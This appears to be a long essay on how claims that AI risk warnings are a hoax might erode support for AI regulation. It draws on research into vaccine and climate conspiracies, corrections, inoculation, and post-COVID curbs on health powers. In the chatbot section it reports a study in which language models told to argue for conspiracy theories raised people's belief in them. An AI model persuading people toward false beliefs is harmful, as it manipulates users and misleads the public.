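In *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, Jolley and Douglas (2014) randomly assigned 188 Americans to read an article accusing the vaccine industry of hiding harm for profit, an article refuting the accusation, or nothing. Everyone then imagined deciding whether to vaccinate a baby against a made-up disease, and rated how likely they would be to do so from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Those who had read the accusation averaged 4.87, compared with 5.47 for those who had read nothing,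 a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread).

Jolley and Douglas excluded people who read too fast or failed attention checks, which removed 30% of those assigned to read the accusation but only 16% of those assigned to read nothing. The result is therefore less secure than it looks, because the people left in the two groups may have differed from the start.

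Climate change is a closer match to AI, because climate scientists are also accused of making up a danger. Jolley and Douglas, in *The social consequences of conspiracism*, gave 191 British students an article calling climate change a hoax by researchers chasing funding, an article arguing that it was real, or no article. On a seven-point scale of plans to reduce their carbon footprint, readers of the hoax article averaged 3.36 and the control group 3.81. The hoax article also reduced students' intentions to vote, give money to a candidate and take part in politics in other ways, from 3.14 to 2.62.

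The drop in political intentions is surprising because the article accused scientists, not politicians. Readers also felt more powerless about politics, which may explain the drop, but their trust in various sources of climate information hardly changed. If the AI hoax claim works the same way, some people might stop writing to their senators about AI without thinking any worse of the scientists. That would further lower the political priority of AI rules, which is already low.

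These outcomes are all intentions, but van der Linden (2015), in *The conspiracy-effect*, measured whether people signed a real petition against global warming. Before being invited to sign, the 310 American adults in the final sample watched two minutes of *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a 2007 film, watched a United Nations clip urging climate action, or did a word puzzle. The paper reports that the conspiracy clip cut the odds of signing by 61% compared with the puzzle, but its table doesn't support this. The counts imply that 20% signed after the conspiracy clip, 27% after the puzzle and 39% after the United Nations clip. A 61% drop in the odds fits the comparison with the United Nations clip, and the gap of about seven points between the conspiracy clip and the puzzle could easily be chance. The conspiracy clip did lower people's average estimate of how many climate scientists accept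 human-caused warming, from 70% to 61%.

Larger studies have failed to reproduce the results from 2014. *Fighting fire with fire* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, including Douglas, 2025) adapted the original articles for two experiments, one with 720 Americans on COVID-19 vaccines and one with 1,077 on climate change. Neither article changed people's belief in the conspiracy or their intentions. The vaccine experiment may have had little chance of finding an effect, because its volunteers came from Reddit and almost none of them believed the conspiracy theories afterwards. But the climate experiment deliberately recruited hundreds of people who rejected climate science, and it also found no effect.

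Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that by the 2020s most people had already heard these claims and made up their minds. They cite an experiment by Varet and colleagues in which reading a health conspiracy theory made it more believable only if the researchers had invented it. If this is right, the AI hoax claim probably had its greatest effect on people who first heard it in September 2026, and an experiment in 2027 might find no effect because participants had already made up their minds. However, the polls taken before and after Trump's post show no sudden fall in concern, so the claim may not have had much effect even when it was new.

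Effects on behaviour are also inconsistent. In *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure* (2025), misinformation about climate change reduced signatures on an online petition among 413 people but didn't affect two other behaviours. In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), a single true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

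Heavier exposure to misleading claims has a larger effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, some participants read 20 misleading statements about climate science and policy. They were less convinced that climate change was real than people who read none, and they completed fewer pages of a tedious task that benefits the environment. Both effects were around a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Many of the statements did not allege a plot (one complained that wind and solar power raise electricity prices), so the experiment can't show how much an accusation of bad faith adds to the effect of ordinary misinformation. It suggests that a single post about an AI hoax matters much less than a campaign that repeats the charge for months.

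### When a party leader makes the claim

The articles in these experiments had no famous author, whereas Trump's supporters may believe a claim about AI because he makes it. Experiments show that political leaders can change opinion on technical risks. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans either neutral material or an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines by Republican or Democratic politicians. The Republican endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.7% compared with the neutral material and by 7.0% compared with the Democratic endorsement.

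A field experiment also found an effect on behaviour. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Bradley Larsen, Marc Hetherington and colleagues bought YouTube advertisements in which Trump recommended the vaccine, and showed them in about a thousand randomly chosen counties. They estimate that the campaign produced around 104,000 extra vaccinations, or roughly 100 per county, for about $100,000. The effect per county is small, but it came from a short advertisement, and a president can repeat a message many times without paying for advertising.

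In both experiments Republicans heard their own leaders recommend a precaution, which they may not have expected. In his AI post, Trump instead told Republicans, who already worried less than Democrats, that they were right to worry less, so there may have been fewer people left to persuade. A better comparison is *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (2021), in which Katherine Clayton and colleagues showed Americans a series of Trump's tweets attacking the integrity of elections. His supporters lost confidence in elections and became more likely to think them rigged, but they did not become less supportive of democracy or more accepting of political violence. Similarly, Trump's followers might come to think that the AI warnings are a ploy and still want an off switch for dangerous systems.

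A leader's influence can also work in favour of regulation. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope chose issues on which Trump had backed both liberal and conservative policies at different times, and told some Republicans about one position or the other. Many moved toward the position they were told about, even when it was liberal. If Trump decided that AI was dangerous, some of the voters who now agree with him that the warnings are a hoax would presumably follow.

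None of these experiments is about AI, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have told people a party leader's view of catastrophic AI risk and measured how they responded. Someone could run one cheaply by showing one group Trump's post, another Senator Cruz's remark, and a control group neither.

### Correcting false claims

People who give AI warnings might hesitate to answer the hoax claim for fear of strengthening it. This worry goes back to an experiment published in 2010 by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it had them. Psychologists called this the backfire effect, and for several years many journalists assumed it was true of people in general.

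Corrections now seem to strengthen belief in a false claim only very rarely. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues on which partisans would want to resist. They found no correction that made people believe the false claim more. On average, people of every political leaning moved at least somewhat towards the facts. A company or scientist can therefore rebut the theory that OpenAI staged the July break-in with little risk of winning it more believers.

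Correcting a false belief often changes little else. During the 2016 election, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected some of Trump's false claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters accepted the corrections, at least in part, but thought no less of him. Jolley and Douglas's refutation reduced belief in vaccine conspiracies below the control group's level, but its readers were not significantly more willing to vaccinate Sophie, the fictional child in the study. Someone who learns that the AI warnings aren't a plot may go back to being indifferent to them.

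Estimates of how well corrections work also vary. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), covered 56 samples with almost 28,000 people. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, the meta-analysis found that fact-checking and offering another explanation of the events modestly reduced belief. But *Blueprint of a smokescreen* cites a different meta-analysis that found no evidence that fact-checking works against misinformation about science. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the range of claims and measures that researchers pooled.

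### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and refuting it before they hear it. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested this in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. They used an accurate message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and a misleading petition on which more than 31,000 people with science degrees supposedly reject this. When people saw both, the petition cancelled out the effect of the accurate message. If they first read a general warning that some groups try to mislead the public, about a third of the effect survived, and a more detailed warning about the petition preserved about two-thirds. PsyPost reports that the warnings worked equally well for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

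*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* used the same petition with 392 Americans and explained its trick of presenting people as experts when their qualifications are irrelevant. The explanation removed most of the petition's influence. People who learn about a trick can spot it elsewhere, but only where it is used, and the AI hoax claim doesn't rely on fake experts, since Trump cited hardly anyone.

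AI scientists also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so an honest message about expert opinion would be much weaker than the message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Even for climate change, *Blueprint of a smokescreen* describes the effect of inoculation as limited when participants face many different misleading claims at once, as they did in the 12-country experiment.

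The hoax claim can inoculate people against true warnings. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people read arguments for a conspiracy theory before they saw material promoting it. Their belief rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a large effect for this research. This is only one study, but it suggests that order matters. A voter who has already heard that AI companies invent dangers to win contracts can explain the next Amodei essay as a ploy.

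Campaigners for AI rules could accuse their opponents, who have interests too, of conspiring to spread the hoax claim, but this may simply leave people suspicious of everybody. Biddlestone and colleagues tested the tactic on climate change. Before reading the hoax article, some participants read that the owners of a fossil fuel conglomerate had secretly worked with the media to spread climate conspiracy theories. This strengthened their belief in the fossil fuel plot, but it didn't weaken their belief that climate change is a hoax or change their plans to cut emissions.

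### Conversations with a chatbot

People believe conspiracy theories for different reasons, but most corrections are short texts written for everyone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that chatted with the model about something else, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

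A 20% fall in belief leaves most people still believing to some degree, though roughly a quarter of participants dropped below the midpoint of the scale. The effect is still far larger and longer-lasting than those of most earlier corrections. The model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence and not just to the model's fluency.

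Follow-up work supports this explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations stopped working when the model had to persuade people without facts or evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues found that a model told to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as a model told to argue against them lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened the increase in belief, and a corrective conversation could reverse it.

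A chatbot could probably talk some people out of the idea that the AI warnings are a plot. The idea rests on claims about the past that a model can check, such as the claim that only executives with something to sell have warned of extinction. In response, the chatbot could cite Bengio's warnings and the one Altman gave before OpenAI existed. It could also adapt to the user, discussing donors with someone who had read Sacks and election timing with someone who had heard that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated.

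A chatbot would have more trouble showing that the danger from AI is real. In the original experiment people discussed things like the Kennedy assassination, for which the evidence already exists, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast on which experts disagree. Boissin's participants didn't mind hearing about the Moon landings from an AI, but someone who believes that AI companies' warnings are marketing is unlikely to be reassured when OpenAI's own chatbot repeats them. Such a person might take more notice if several rival companies' models gave the same answer, or if a model from a company that plays down the danger gave it and linked to sources the user could read without a chatbot's help. No one seems to have tested this.

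The 2026 result gives suspicious users another reason for caution, because a persuasive conversation feels the same whichever side the model has been told to argue. Using chatbots to win support for AI rules would also look very much like the manipulation that critics such as Strom fear, even if everything the chatbots said were true.

### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Companies and officials can also try to avoid creating suspicion. During the pandemic, health authorities had to decide whether to tell people about the weaknesses of COVID-19 vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the options in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people. Half of the participants were Danes and half were Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.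 Some read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine. Others read specific messages that openly described either its good features or its bad ones.

Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine, as officials had feared, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority with good news should therefore give the details. An authority with bad news faces a choice, because honesty means somewhat fewer vaccinations now, but vagueness doesn't recover them and leaves people more suspicious.

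Other evidence supports this. Harvard School of Public Health describes a randomised trial of UK adults in April 2021 that compared a message written to persuade people to get vaccinated with one that set out the evidence for and against. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About six in ten of this group felt that key information had been missing. People aren't always good judges of what changed their minds, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experiments.

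Campaigners who warn about AI might prefer not to mention that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, that many experts think it very unlikely, that safety rules could delay useful medicines, and that some rules would benefit the largest companies. If Petersen and colleagues' results apply to AI warnings, mentioning these weak points will lose some support for a law now but make the campaigners easier to believe next time.

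This matters more when a speaker needs to be believed repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-sided warning wins over 12 of every 100 new listeners and a candid one wins over 8. After each one-sided warning, opponents expose something it left out, and the speaker's next warning persuades a third fewer people. The second one-sided warning then wins over 8 and the third about 5, while each candid warning still wins over 8. The one-sided speaker leads by 25 to 24 after three warnings, but the candid speaker leads by 32 to 29 after four. A campaign that needs a single vote next month may therefore gain by overstating its case, but a law that has to survive several changes of government probably needs advocates whom people still believe years later.

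Openly admitting uncertainty can also reduce trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, replaced a web page stating that vaccines don't cause autism with one stating that a link could not be ruled out. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version, the new version or neither. The new version made vaccines seem riskier and made people less willing to get vaccinated, less trusting of the agency and more open to conspiracy theories.

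The two findings are compatible, because Petersen and colleagues' open messages gave people specific facts, while the new web page suggested doubt where there was hardly any. Someone warning about AI should say plainly that the chance of extinction is unknown and that the break-in at Hugging Face happened. It would be equally misleading to express doubt about both or confidence about both.

### Answering a suspicion that is partly true

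Corrections and chatbots work by supplying facts that contradict a belief, so they work much better against the false claim that somebody staged the July incident than against the charge that Anthropic wants rules that would benefit it, which the facts partly support. A company that flatly denies any self-interest is easy to rebut, and people who catch it misleading them about its motives have reason to doubt its warnings about the danger.

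A better answer is to admit the interest and argue that the danger doesn't depend on it. An executive could say, "We would probably benefit from this rule, and here is how." But an admission isn't enough by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Volunteers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice too little and guessed less accurately than those who weren't told.

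The volunteers had difficulty because they couldn't count the coins. Disclosure is more useful when listeners, or somebody they trust, can check the advice. An AI company that says its model can break into a well-defended network can let outside testers try it. A company that predicts a dangerous ability within a year can say exactly what it expects and by when, so that people can hold it to the forecast. Jones's complaint about the lack of detail in Coxon's post was fair, and a checkable claim would have answered it better than an assurance of sincerity. No one can check claims about extinction itself in time, but a speaker who has been right about several smaller things has earned some credibility on extinction too.

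Campaigners may not need to remove the suspicion to win support for regulation. Biddlestone and colleagues cite work by Winter and colleagues on wind farms, which people prone to conspiracy beliefs are more likely to oppose. A short message about the farms' benefits made even these people more willing to support them, without trying to change their view of the world. Campaigners could similarly argue that AI companies will always look after their own interests, and that this is a good reason to make them submit to outside tests. People who think the risk warnings are marketing can agree with this argument, but it will do little to persuade those who think the testers are part of the plot.

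## The COVID-19 record

In most experiments on conspiracy claims, people read an article and, a few minutes later, say what they intend to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who suspected a hoax had to decide for months whether to obey real rules, and legislators then had to decide how much power health officials should keep.

Suspicion was common from the start. *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?* (Imhoff and Lamberty, 2020) cites an American survey from early March 2020 in which 44% thought the threat was being exaggerated for political reasons and 13% were convinced that the virus was a hoax. Governments acted anyway. The virus immediately became the top political priority, and American officials could use existing emergency powers instead of waiting for a new law. An AI safety law usually has to compete for politicians' attention and then pass a vote, so suspicion has more chances to stop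 it.

### Who followed the rules

Imhoff and Lamberty surveyed 220 Americans in the third week of March 2020, and another 288 Americans and 298 Britons on 25 March. They asked separately about the belief that the virus was a hoax, or harmless and deliberately exaggerated, and the contradictory belief that somebody had made it on purpose, for instance to reduce the population. Participants also reported how far they were taking precautions, such as washing their hands and avoiding crowds, and making preparations for themselves, such as buying weapons, withdrawing cash or using alternative remedies.

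People who believed COVID-19 was a hoax took fewer precautions. Among people with the same view of the virus's origin, each extra point on the seven-point hoax scale was associated with about 0.35 to 0.45 points less protective behaviour in the American samples and 0.20 points less in the British one. Britons who believed in a hoax were also more willing to break the lockdown that had just begun. Belief that the virus was human-made had no clear link to precautions, but it was associated with more self-centred preparation.

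People who held one belief tended to hold the other. In the larger American sample, people who called the virus a hoax also hoarded and armed themselves more, so they may not have firmly believed it was harmless. The link between hoax belief and precautions was also no longer statistically significant in one check that controlled for political outlook, personality, age and fear of the virus.

Still, the distinction is useful for AI. Unlike people who call the warnings a hoax, someone who thinks a sinister elite is building AI to dominate everyone else may be very frightened of it. But they may prefer to protect their own family rather than rely on a regulator they think is part of the plot.

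Larger studies support the distinction but suggest the overall effect is small. Bierwiaczonek, Gundersen and Kunst (2022), in *The role of conspiracy beliefs for COVID-19 health responses*, pooled 53 studies covering 78,625 people in 23 countries. The correlation between conspiracy beliefs and support for or use of preventive measures was −0.13, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Conspiracy beliefs therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in people's support for or use of these measures. Belief that the virus was a bioweapon had practically no link to prevention, while belief in the other COVID-19 conspiracy theories had a correlation of −0.20.

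The link also varied by protective measure. It was strongest for vaccination (−0.31), though the studies measured attitudes and intentions before vaccines were widely available. It was weak for social distancing (−0.10) and absent for masks and handwashing. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues suggest that believers may resist a measure most when they expect it to harm them, through loneliness or side effects. This fits Hetherington's argument that trust matters most when a policy requires sacrifice.

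### Whether the beliefs came first

People who don't want to obey a rule may adopt a conspiracy theory as an excuse, so these correlations don't show that the theories caused disobedience. *A longitudinal analysis of conspiracy beliefs and Covid-19 health responses* (van Prooijen, Amodio and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the same 4,913 Dutch people in April, June and December 2020. Conspiracy beliefs in one survey predicted less distancing in the next, even after the researchers controlled for earlier distancing. Distancing also predicted later beliefs, but more weakly. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same person, beliefs predicted distancing between April and June but not afterwards. Results for lockdown support were inconsistent.

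*A continuous time meta-analysis* (Stasielowicz, 2022) combined 13 samples with 12,696 people and found that conspiracy beliefs and compliance with COVID-19 rules affected each other equally strongly. It also found some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect. Conspiracy beliefs therefore probably reduced compliance a little, and people who were already breaking the rules probably became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The second process could also affect AI rules, because a company or politician who already dislikes a safety law could use the claim that AI risk is a hoax to oppose it.

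Even a small effect can matter when rules are rarely enforced. Van Prooijen, Etienne and colleagues (2023), in *Conspiracy beliefs prospectively predict health behavior and well-being during a pandemic*, followed 5,745 Dutch people from April to December 2020. Those who believed conspiracy theories in April were later more likely to have had too many visitors at home or gone to an overcrowded party or bar. They also wore masks less and were less likely to have been tested for COVID-19, but those who were tested were more likely to be positive. Only two people in the sample had been fined for breaking the rules, so compliance was mostly voluntary.

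### Trust in governments and in other people

Conspiracy beliefs are an extreme form of distrust, and milder distrust may matter more because far more people feel it. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted the rates for season, altitude, national income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related viruses, then tested whether other features of each country predicted the remaining differences.

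Trust in government and in other people predicted fewer COVID-19 infections, but official scores for pandemic preparedness did not. If the relationship is causal, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40.3% fewer if they had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do. Trust in science had no significant link to infections. People may be more willing to follow a tiresome rule when they expect their neighbours to follow it too, whatever they think of scientists.

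The 40.3% figure is much less certain than it looks. Bollyky and colleagues compared whole countries, not individuals, and tested each feature separately, so the apparent effect of trust may be due to something else, such as corruption or inequality, which tend to be higher in countries where people distrust each other. The infection rates were estimates from a model, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, when a government's failures could already have reduced trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoided this last problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and found lower COVID-19 mortality where people had trusted each other more.

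### Masks and the experts who changed their minds

Early in 2020, Canadian health officials advised the public against wearing masks. It was not yet clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and officials feared that people would misuse masks and hospitals would run short of them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice on 2 April. Canada's federal health experts said on 6 April that masks could help, and officially recommended them on 20 May.

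This reversal let Merkley and Loewen (2020), in *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public’s Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, see who follows new expert advice. Between March and July 2020 they surveyed 27,615 Canadians and measured anti-intellectualism, meaning general distrust of experts, including doctors, scientists and professors. In early April distrustful people were about as likely as others to wear a mask. By early July mask wearing had risen from 21% to 81% among the most trusting people, but to only 46% among people near the distrustful end of the scale. There was no similar gap between people on the left and right.

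Merkley and Loewen also interviewed some people twice, and between interviews mask wearing rose by about 23 points among the most trusting and 7 points among the highly distrustful. Following the same people makes it less likely that the gap comes simply from comparing different sorts of people, although some trait related to distrust could still be responsible. In an experiment, trusting people chose news stories with an expert in the headline 7 points more often than stories without one, while distrustful people had no preference. If the same is true of AI, putting Hinton's name on a warning will neither attract distrustful people nor drive them away.

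Merkley and Loewen found no significant difference in trust in experts between Canadians surveyed before and after the American and Canadian announcements reversing advice on masks. Trust in doctors and scientists did fall by about two points among people they interviewed twice, but they suspect that an early surge of trust was fading. In December 2024, however, a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that officials had reversed themselves on masks without showing the public the data, and that distrust had soared as a result. The Canadian surveys ended in July 2020 and cover a less polarised country, so they don't rule out such an effect in the United States.

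The Dutch authorities had a weaker excuse than the Canadians. Van Prooijen, Etienne and colleagues note that the government and health authorities at first declared masks ineffective, during a major shortage of them. Masks became compulsory in indoor public places that December. A Dutch citizen could reasonably suspect that officials had played down masks to save them for hospitals. Officials could have said that the evidence was uncertain and that nurses needed the masks first. Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments suggest that such openness would have protected trust.

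### The laboratory and the label

The laboratory episode is more awkward for people who study conspiracy theories, because some of them helped make the mistake. In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in *The Lancet* that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" suggesting the virus did not have a natural origin. One organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal did not publish a fuller statement of his interests until June 2021.

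Researchers also labelled claims of a laboratory origin as conspiracy theories. Imhoff and Lamberty counted people as leaning towards a conspiracy theory if they disagreed that laboratory creation was "nonsense". *The Paradox of Conspiracy Theory* reproduces a list that includes an escape from a Chinese laboratory alongside the claims that 5G spreads COVID-19 and that Bill Gates is behind it. But a laboratory can leak a virus by accident, without any plot, even if somebody then covers it up. That is very different from the claim that someone released a bioweapon to rule the world.

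Later inquiries have not settled where the virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information it needed. US intelligence agencies had already concluded that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon. So it was reasonable in 2020 to suspect an accident, even if that theory proves false, but not to suspect a bioweapon.

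It is hard to say how much this reduced trust, because people were also arguing about vaccines and school closures when opinion on the lab-leak theory shifted. But AI scientists could easily repeat the error. If they dismiss the charge that companies profit from alarm along with Trump's claim of a "SICK conspiracy", one leaked marketing memo could discredit their rejection of both.

### Laws that reduced health officials' powers

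The most lasting damage from distrust came after the first emergency had passed. KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat* reports that legislators in all 50 US states proposed bills to curb public health powers, and that at least 26 states passed laws permanently weakening those powers. Republican legislators led the effort, with support from voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates. Some governors vetoed the bills. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that at least 17 states had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid, and that at least nine had banned or limited mask mandates.

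The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), at Temple University, used a narrower definition and found 21 states with new limits on the emergency orders that governors and state health agencies can issue. The Nation's Health gives examples of the laws. North Dakota requires elected officials to approve a health officer's emergency actions. Tennessee stopped its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. Kansas allowed counties to issue weaker orders than the governor's.

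States were still restricting public health powers in 2025. According to ASTHO, the association of state health officials, Montana barred local health boards from requiring vaccines or medicines as part of quarantine. Utah took away health departments' power to issue "orders of constraint", which they could use in an emergency to ban gatherings or isolate people.

NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that by June 2026, when Americans were worried about hantavirus and Ebola, more than half the states had changed their public health powers, and many had weakened them. At least 15 laws in 11 states, including Alabama, Louisiana and Virginia, restricted declarations of a health emergency, which officials need before they can mobilise staff and suspend bureaucratic rules. Kansas and Utah had limited quarantine or isolation, and Florida, Oklahoma and Texas had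 cut back the power to require masks. NPR doesn't count repeals, so it is unclear exactly how many of the 2021 laws are still in force, but much of the rollback clearly remains.

LawAtlas' *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies* also includes laws that strengthened health officials' powers. James Hodge, a professor of public health law at Arizona State University, told NPR that he was "fine with" more accountability for the most restrictive measures. People may accept a long lockdown more readily if a legislature has to approve it. But Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University thinks the country is much less able to handle a health emergency, partly because health departments have also lost political backing and experienced leaders. Some officials who faced threats over COVID-19 have become reluctant to use even the powers they still have.

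Courts narrowed these powers too. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* notes that the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin ruled that health orders went beyond what the law allowed, though most state courts still read such powers broadly. Federal courts blocked the mask rule on public transport and vaccine mandates for federal employees and contractors. They relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The US Supreme Court has since applied the doctrine to environmental law. An agency that tried to regulate advanced AI under an old, vaguely worded statute could expect the same challenge.

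This is the clearest case in which distrust outlasted an emergency and left the regulator smaller. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hoax claims, because a voter could believe that the virus was deadly and still be furious that a school had stayed closed for a year. Gostin says the backlash has become "part of our national lore of overreaching government", which is a complaint about government power. The accusation that AI safety is a pretext for control may therefore threaten a law's survival more than the accusation that nobody is in danger.

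### Whether officials earned the distrust

One view is that governments lost trust by performing badly. *Trust in Government Actions During the COVID-19 Crisis* cites a case study of Britain in which the government's inaction and misinformation turned public trust into distrust. Its own comparison of countries supports this view. On this account, people lose trust in a government that does too little as well as one that does too much, but American legislators punished officials only for doing too much.

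Others blame politicians and the media. In *From Vulnerability to Hope*, a study of rural Americans, a man given the pseudonym Paul said the most stressful part of the pandemic was how some people in government and the media had "downplayed the virus and politicized public health responses". Another participant, a Republican, was saddened that anyone would use the virus "as a tool for political gain". *Anti-intellectualism amid the COVID-19 pandemic* analysed hostile tweets about Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, and found that attacks on scientists' motives were more common than attacks on their knowledge. Critics of AI warnings also often attack the motives of the people giving them rather than their knowledge.

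Both views are partly right. The Dutch mask advice and the *Lancet* letter gave people good reasons for suspicion, which politicians did not invent. But Americans in every state heard the same federal advice on masks, and mainly Republicans turned the anger into laws. Official mistakes may explain the suspicion, but party politics better explains where regulators lost powers because of it. The second view fits Canada slightly less well, because distrust of experts predicted who wore masks there even without a bitter fight between the parties.

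### How far the comparison goes

COVID-19 rules applied to everyone. Vaccination and distancing, as Bierwiaczonek and colleagues write, rely "heavily on the compliance of all", so each person who believed COVID-19 was a hoax could weaken them directly. AI safety rules would mainly bind a few companies, and their safety tests don't depend on whether the public believes in the danger. A regulator can also inspect five companies far more easily than the Dutch police could count the guests in every home. Public suspicion should therefore do less harm to compliance with AI rules than it did to compliance with pandemic rules. Trust between the companies may matter more, since each has a reason to cut corners if it expects its rivals to do so.

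Voters would also have less cause for a backlash, because rules about testing AI models wouldn't disrupt their lives as school closures did. But the protection would be less visible. During the pandemic, people could see full hospitals or lose a relative, and some still thought the danger was exaggerated. The gravest harm from AI is a forecast, and if safety rules prevent it, people who called the warnings a hoax will say they were right.

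An emergency order to switch off a dangerous AI system would resemble a lockdown much more than a testing rule would. Voters of both parties like the idea of an off switch. But if an official used one, people who rely on AI at work could lose it overnight because of a danger they could not see, and legislators might respond as they did to health officials in 2021.

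## The climate policy record

Climate change resembles advanced AI more closely than COVID-19 does. Scientists warned about it long before most people could feel its effects, and critics have accused them for decades of making it up. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", and he later grouped it with the AI warnings in his hoax post. Governments have also had time to pass climate laws, run them for years and repeal some, so the record shows which laws lasted as well as which were popular.

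### Conspiracy belief in 25 countries

If a general tendency to suspect conspiracies made people reject climate science, it should do so in almost every country. Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding tested this in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (2018). In spring 2016 they surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries about four conspiracy theories unrelated to science: the Kennedy assassination, the death of Princess Diana, the attacks of September 2001 and a secret New World Order.

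In the United States, people who believed these conspiracy theories were more likely to doubt that humans are changing the climate. The correlation was 0.22, compared with −0.02 for the other 24 countries combined. Singapore's correlation was close to the American one, but in Canada and Mexico believers were slightly less sceptical about climate change. Each country's figure is rough because only about 160 people per country passed the attention check, but the gap between the United States and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

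Even in the United States, political views mattered more than conspiracy belief. The correlation between right-wing views and climate scepticism was 0.44 there and 0.09 elsewhere. Squaring the US correlations shows that political views accounted for about 19% of the variation in climate scepticism and conspiracy belief for about 5%.

Someone who believes in many conspiracies can therefore still accept climate science, unless people they listen to tell them that it is a conspiracy too. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that American think tanks and politicians spread that message. They also found that right-wing views were more closely linked to climate scepticism in countries with higher carbon emissions per person, perhaps because more people there stand to lose from climate rules.

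Conspiracy theories about climate change can also claim that the danger is being hidden. In four studies, de Gourville and colleagues distinguished "denialist" theories, which hold that climate change is exaggerated, from "warmist" theories, which hold that powerful people are suppressing the science. General conspiracy belief was connected to both. Someone prone to conspiracy beliefs could likewise think that AI companies invented the danger or that they are hiding how bad it is, and only the first belief gives them a reason to oppose safety rules.

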